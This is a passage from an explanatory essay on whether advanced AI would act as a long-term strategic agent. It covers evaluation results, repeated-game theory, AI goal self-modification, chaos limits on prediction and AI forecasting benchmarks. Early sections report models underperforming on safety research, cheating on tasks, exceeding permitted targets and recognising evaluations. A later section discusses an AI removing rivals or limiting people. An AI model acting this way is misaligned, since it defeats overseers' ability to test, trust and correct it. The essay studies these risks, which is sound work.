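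In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had put less effort into some safety research, for reasons the company could not fully identify. This evidence is also ambiguous, because the model might have been serving a distant goal or reacting to that kind of task. It would be better evidence of strategy if a model repeatedly accepted a worse result now to gain something later, and did so for the same end in quite different situations.

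Cheating may still be a warning sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such models are likely to cause more serious trouble when more is at stake. An Anthropic study from August 2026 gives this view some support. Models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This is a reason to worry about how far bad habits spread, which is a different problem from long-term planning.

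### From present models to later ones

These experiments are evidence against the claim that any capable AI must be a strategic agent, since very capable models still fail on long tasks in ways that serve no apparent goal. A defender of the claim can reply that the models are not capable enough yet. No test of present models can settle that, so how behavior changes as models become more capable matters more than how they behave now.

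Shadarevian and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally better at strategic games, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did no better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Strategic skill is useful for many tasks, and every developer wants more capable models, so a forecaster can reasonably expect it to keep rising overall. Cooperation has fallen in some model families and risen in others. Affonso found that it fell among OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50 percent in GPT-4o to 39 in GPT-4.1 and 6 in GPT-5. It rose among Google's "Flash" models, from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to about 28 in 2.5 and 57 in Gemini 3. A forecast for either company based on the other's trend would have been wrong.

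Misconduct can change just as quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In Gray Swan's test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent. Developers can evidently change this conduct a good deal from one model to the next, so a current model's rate is a poor forecast of a later model's.

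Good results are also becoming harder to interpret. The AI news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra can tell when it is being evaluated, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this made its own tests less useful. An honest model would behave well in a test, but so would a strategic model that recognised the test and aimed to be released. If both would score 0 percent, the score cannot distinguish them, so tests of conduct are least informative about the strategic agents that the forecast describes.

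Model designs also change. According to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Astra uses a new technique called recurrent depth, which generally means passing information through the same layers several times. Astra also relies less than earlier models on reasoning it writes out. Payne and Affonso both used written reasoning to interpret their models' behavior, and researchers will have less of it to read if later models follow Astra.

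Experiments that vary how models are trained are more useful for forecasting than measurements of finished models. The Anthropic study of cheating, for example, links something developers do in training to how a model behaves afterwards. If that link holds across several generations of models, a forecaster who knows how a company plans to train its next model can predict something about how that model will behave. The link might not hold for a new design, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment on each one.

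## How predictable would a strategic AI be, and how far ahead could it plan?

Suppose an advanced AI turns out to be a strategic agent, and a forecaster somehow knows its goals. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it would defect. But an AI would probably deal with the same companies, governments and other AIs repeatedly, and game theory predicts much less about repeated games.

### Why repetition makes prediction harder

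Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. As before, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player values a point in the next round at δ times a point now, because they are impatient or because the game might end. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and one in the round after that is worth 0.81.

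Suppose that both cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect for ever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.5

Lasting cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when the weight on the next round is at least 0.5. Lasting defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the weight, because nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects.

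Some equilibria favor one player. For example, both players might cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds player 2 cooperates and player 1 defects. Player 1 then averages 4 points a round and player 2 only 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, player 2 does best to keep to it once δ reaches about 0.85, since permanent defection would yield only 1 point a round.

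These are examples of the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game allows can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure 1 point a round by always defecting. In the proof, the players follow a pattern that produces the chosen payoffs, under the threat that if one departs from it, the other will hold that player to what they could secure alone for long enough to wipe out the gain.

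According to the theory, a strategic AI would not accept an average below 1 point a round, however clever the other player was, but its average could be anything from 1 to about 4.3. Knowing that the AI is perfectly rational does not narrow this range. Similarly, knowing that drivers want to avoid a crash would not let anyone predict that they keep left in Britain and right in France. A forecaster would need to know what each player expected of the other, which depends on their history and, for an AI, on its training.

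Players who can talk beforehand would presumably avoid the equilibria that are bad for both. They would still have to settle who gets 4 and who gets 1.5, or whether both get 3.

### Could an AI change its own goals?

So far the players' goals have stayed fixed. Omohundro expected AI systems to correct inconsistent preferences and also to protect their goals. An AI that wants only paperclips would judge a proposal to make it want thumbtacks instead by how many paperclips would result, so it would normally refuse. He allowed some exceptions, such as an AI that acquires a taste for revenge to deter attackers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this exception.

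In the simplest case, two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. One rewrites its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, and proves this to the other. The other must now choose between $20 and nothing, and will probably take the $20. By its old goals, the first agent has gained from the change. But if both agents do this, neither gets anything. Each wants to commit while the other gives way, so deciding whether to rewrite one's goals is another game with more than one equilibrium.

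An AI might also rewrite its goals to make its promises believable. Suppose it promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by giving her the reward, and if she foresees this, she has no reason to treat it well. The AI could get her cooperation if she could see that it had made itself hate breaking promises. In a repeated game, a reputation for honesty can also make its promises believable. But Miller and colleagues point out that reputation is a weaker guarantee for an AI that can rewrite its goals, because it could cheat first and make itself trustworthy afterwards.

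Complete honesty is not always an advantage either. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if unsure. If everyone knows the AI cannot lie, it will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one and it loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows it can lie, the attacker learns nothing and raids the fields every time. Suppose losing the castle does 100 units of damage and a raid does 10. The average damage is then 50 if the AI cannot lie and 10 if it can. If a raid did 60, honesty would be better. Someone predicting whether the AI would make itself honest would have to know how much damage each outcome does.

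Miller and colleagues think an AI would usually change its goals only if it cared how other agents treated it and those agents could at least partly observe its goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goals. An AI with a few rivals would change them somewhat, but the researchers are very uncertain how. If many similar AIs competed intensely, they expect each would give up nearly all of its original goals for whatever helped it survive. The last case might be the easiest to forecast, because the goals developers gave each AI would hardly matter.

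A series of small changes to an AI's goals can also reverse them. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips allying itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and both then adopt an equal mixture of the two goals. They meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goals as well. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks justify the change under their mixed goals. The first AI has made two changes, each sensible by the goals it had at the time, and now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have avoided this by binding itself to refuse any change that was bad by its original goal.

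The argument works for an agent that can edit its goals and show them to others. Current AI systems are not much like this, because a trained network has no line of code that specifies its goals, and researchers cannot reliably read those goals from its internal workings. An AI could also make a promise believable without changing its goals, for example by leaving a deposit with a third party that it would forfeit if it broke the promise. Goal changes might therefore be rarer than Miller and colleagues suggest. Still, a strategic agent is supposed to have stable goals, and they describe situations in which strategic reasoning would lead it to change them.

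### How fast small errors grow

A strategic AI would also have forecasting problems, since its plans depend on what happens next in the world. Some of these problems would remain no matter how intelligent it was.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, an initial error ε becomes ε × 2ᵗ after t days. A forecast is useless once the error reaches some size L, which happens after:

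t = log₂(L/ε) days

If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times finer extend the forecast by log₂(1,000), or about ten days. Measurements a million times finer extend it by about twenty days, and each further ten days requires another thousandfold improvement.

In 2023 AI Impacts published two essays on the limits of prediction, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Pinball is a good example because it becomes unpredictable so quickly. Suppose each bounce off a round bumper multiplies the error in the ball's position by five. After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to more than 2 centimetres, roughly the size of the bumper. A faster computer would not help, because nobody can measure the position of a steel ball much more finely than the width of an atom.

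Chaotic systems can still be partly predictable. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but small errors in predicting them take millions of years to become important. Averages can also be predictable when details are not. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Nobody has measured a doubling time for errors about politics or business. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that prediction in these areas fails mainly for lack of data. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises his evidence. In one competition, 160 teams used machine learning and years of detailed records to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents, but their models did "only slightly better" than chance. Sunstein concedes that AI may sometimes forecast better than people, and that with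 enough data it might give accurate probabilities even for complex systems. The competition is good evidence about those models and records, but it does not show how much an AI could learn from far more data, whereas the limit on predicting pinball is known.

### Does planning favour AI less than skill does?

In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take over it by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used these limits to argue that AI would have a smaller advantage over people in long-term planning than in short-term tasks, because over long periods uncertainty outweighs the benefit of thinking harder. People could also use AI systems built for short tasks, such as writing programs or analysing data, and keep the long-term decisions for themselves. An AI with long-term goals would then face people with access to much the same short-term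 skills. Barak and Edelman added that successful business and political leaders seem to depend less on exceptional intelligence than, say, mathematicians do.

Suppose errors in forecasting a chaotic system double every day, and people can forecast it 20 days ahead. An AI with measurements a thousand times finer could forecast it about 30 days ahead, because its smaller initial error would take ten more days to grow as large. Those ten days could decide a contest that lasts a month, but both the people and the AI could forecast less than 1 percent of the span of a ten-year plan.

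A planner does not have to predict everything that will happen if it can correct its course along the way. If a ship is one kilometre off course and the error doubles every day, it will be more than 1,000 kilometres off after ten days. If the navigator checks the position every day and steers back to within a kilometre of the course, the ship will never be more than two kilometres off. Sensitivity to small changes can even mean that steering takes less effort. In the 1980s NASA was able to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet using little fuel, because small pushes at the right moments greatly changed its path around the Earth and Moon.

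A planner can also move towards situations that are easier to predict. Good pinball players catch the ball on a raised flipper and let it come to rest before they aim, so they don't have to calculate twelve bounces. Companies do something similar when they sign long contracts or keep cash in reserve. This is the most worrying reply to Barak and Edelman, because an AI could make its own future more predictable by removing rivals or limiting what people can do.

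Finally, an agent can win without foreseeing how it will win, as Kasparov would against a club player. If an AI has a 55 percent chance of winning each of a thousand independent contests, it has a 99.9 percent chance of winning more than half. It needs no long-term plan beyond continuing to compete. But a long series of contests is dangerous for the AI if a single mistake can be fatal. If each contest carries a 1 percent risk that people will discover what the AI is doing and shut it down, its chance of surviving all thousand is about 1 in 23,000.

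Barak and Edelman could accept most of this. In the examples of the ship and the thousand contests, long-term success comes from using short-term skill repeatedly, and they expect AI tools to give people that skill too. The remaining dispute is whether people could keep up with an AI working alone. They would need tools they could trust, and they would have to approve decisions as quickly as the AI could make them. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could carry out a detailed secret plan over decades. It is much less reassuring about AI systems that gain influence gradually because they do each job better than the people they replace.

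### How well AI systems forecast now

AI forecasting systems have improved very quickly. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws his judgement of a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. (He has been working with Preseen, a company that makes an AI forecaster.)

One test of AI forecasting is the Metaculus Cup, in which people and machines forecast new questions about current events each week for about four months. In the spring 2026 season, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third, as Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won for the first time in the summer season, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A season has only about fifty questions, so luck has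 a large effect on who comes first.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead in each season. The last column converts it into an example in which the bots gave the true outcome a 50 percent chance:

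| Season | Professionals' lead | Professionals' probability if the bots said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | 54.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 59.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 50.1% |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 percent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

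The most disputed result comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in the institute's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the test's human benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI.

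Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, replied in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus comparison, which also ended almost level, avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same new questions each season.

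Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the current market price, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, matched those prices almost perfectly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compares 527 sets of forecasts with the prices and finds that 442 were significantly worse than the price itself. None was demonstrably better after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest to beating the price were from Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. On ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50 percent scores 50, the benchmark's standard models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

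This weakens the claim that the typical AI system has much judgement of its own, but it does not show that superforecasters are better than the best system. Dominus also cautions that how close a forecast is to the market price does not show how the system made the forecast, partly because outside developers do not publish what information they give their systems.

A planner has to know what would happen if it took one action instead of another, and ordinary forecasting questions of the form "will this happen?" do not test that. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, will Y happen?") than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. Even a correct conditional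 forecast can mislead a planner. For example, if a party tends to win elections during recessions, its victory predicts a weak economy without causing one.

The institute is studying the difference in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times, which they can't do with a real election. They do not yet know whether skill in the game carries over to the real world.

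AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI. Alexander writes that in early summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Any AI that planned around the arrival of more capable systems would have to forecast them more accurately than this.

All of these tests run over weeks or months, and even ForecastBench's oldest questions go back only to 2024, so they cannot show how well AI systems foresee events decades away. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1990 and ask it about the years since, but it would have far less to learn from than current models do, so its score would be a poor guide to how well they forecast. The direct method is to record current systems' forecasts and wait, but a test at Tetlock's longest range, 25 years, would not produce results until 2051, long after people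 had stopped using those systems.
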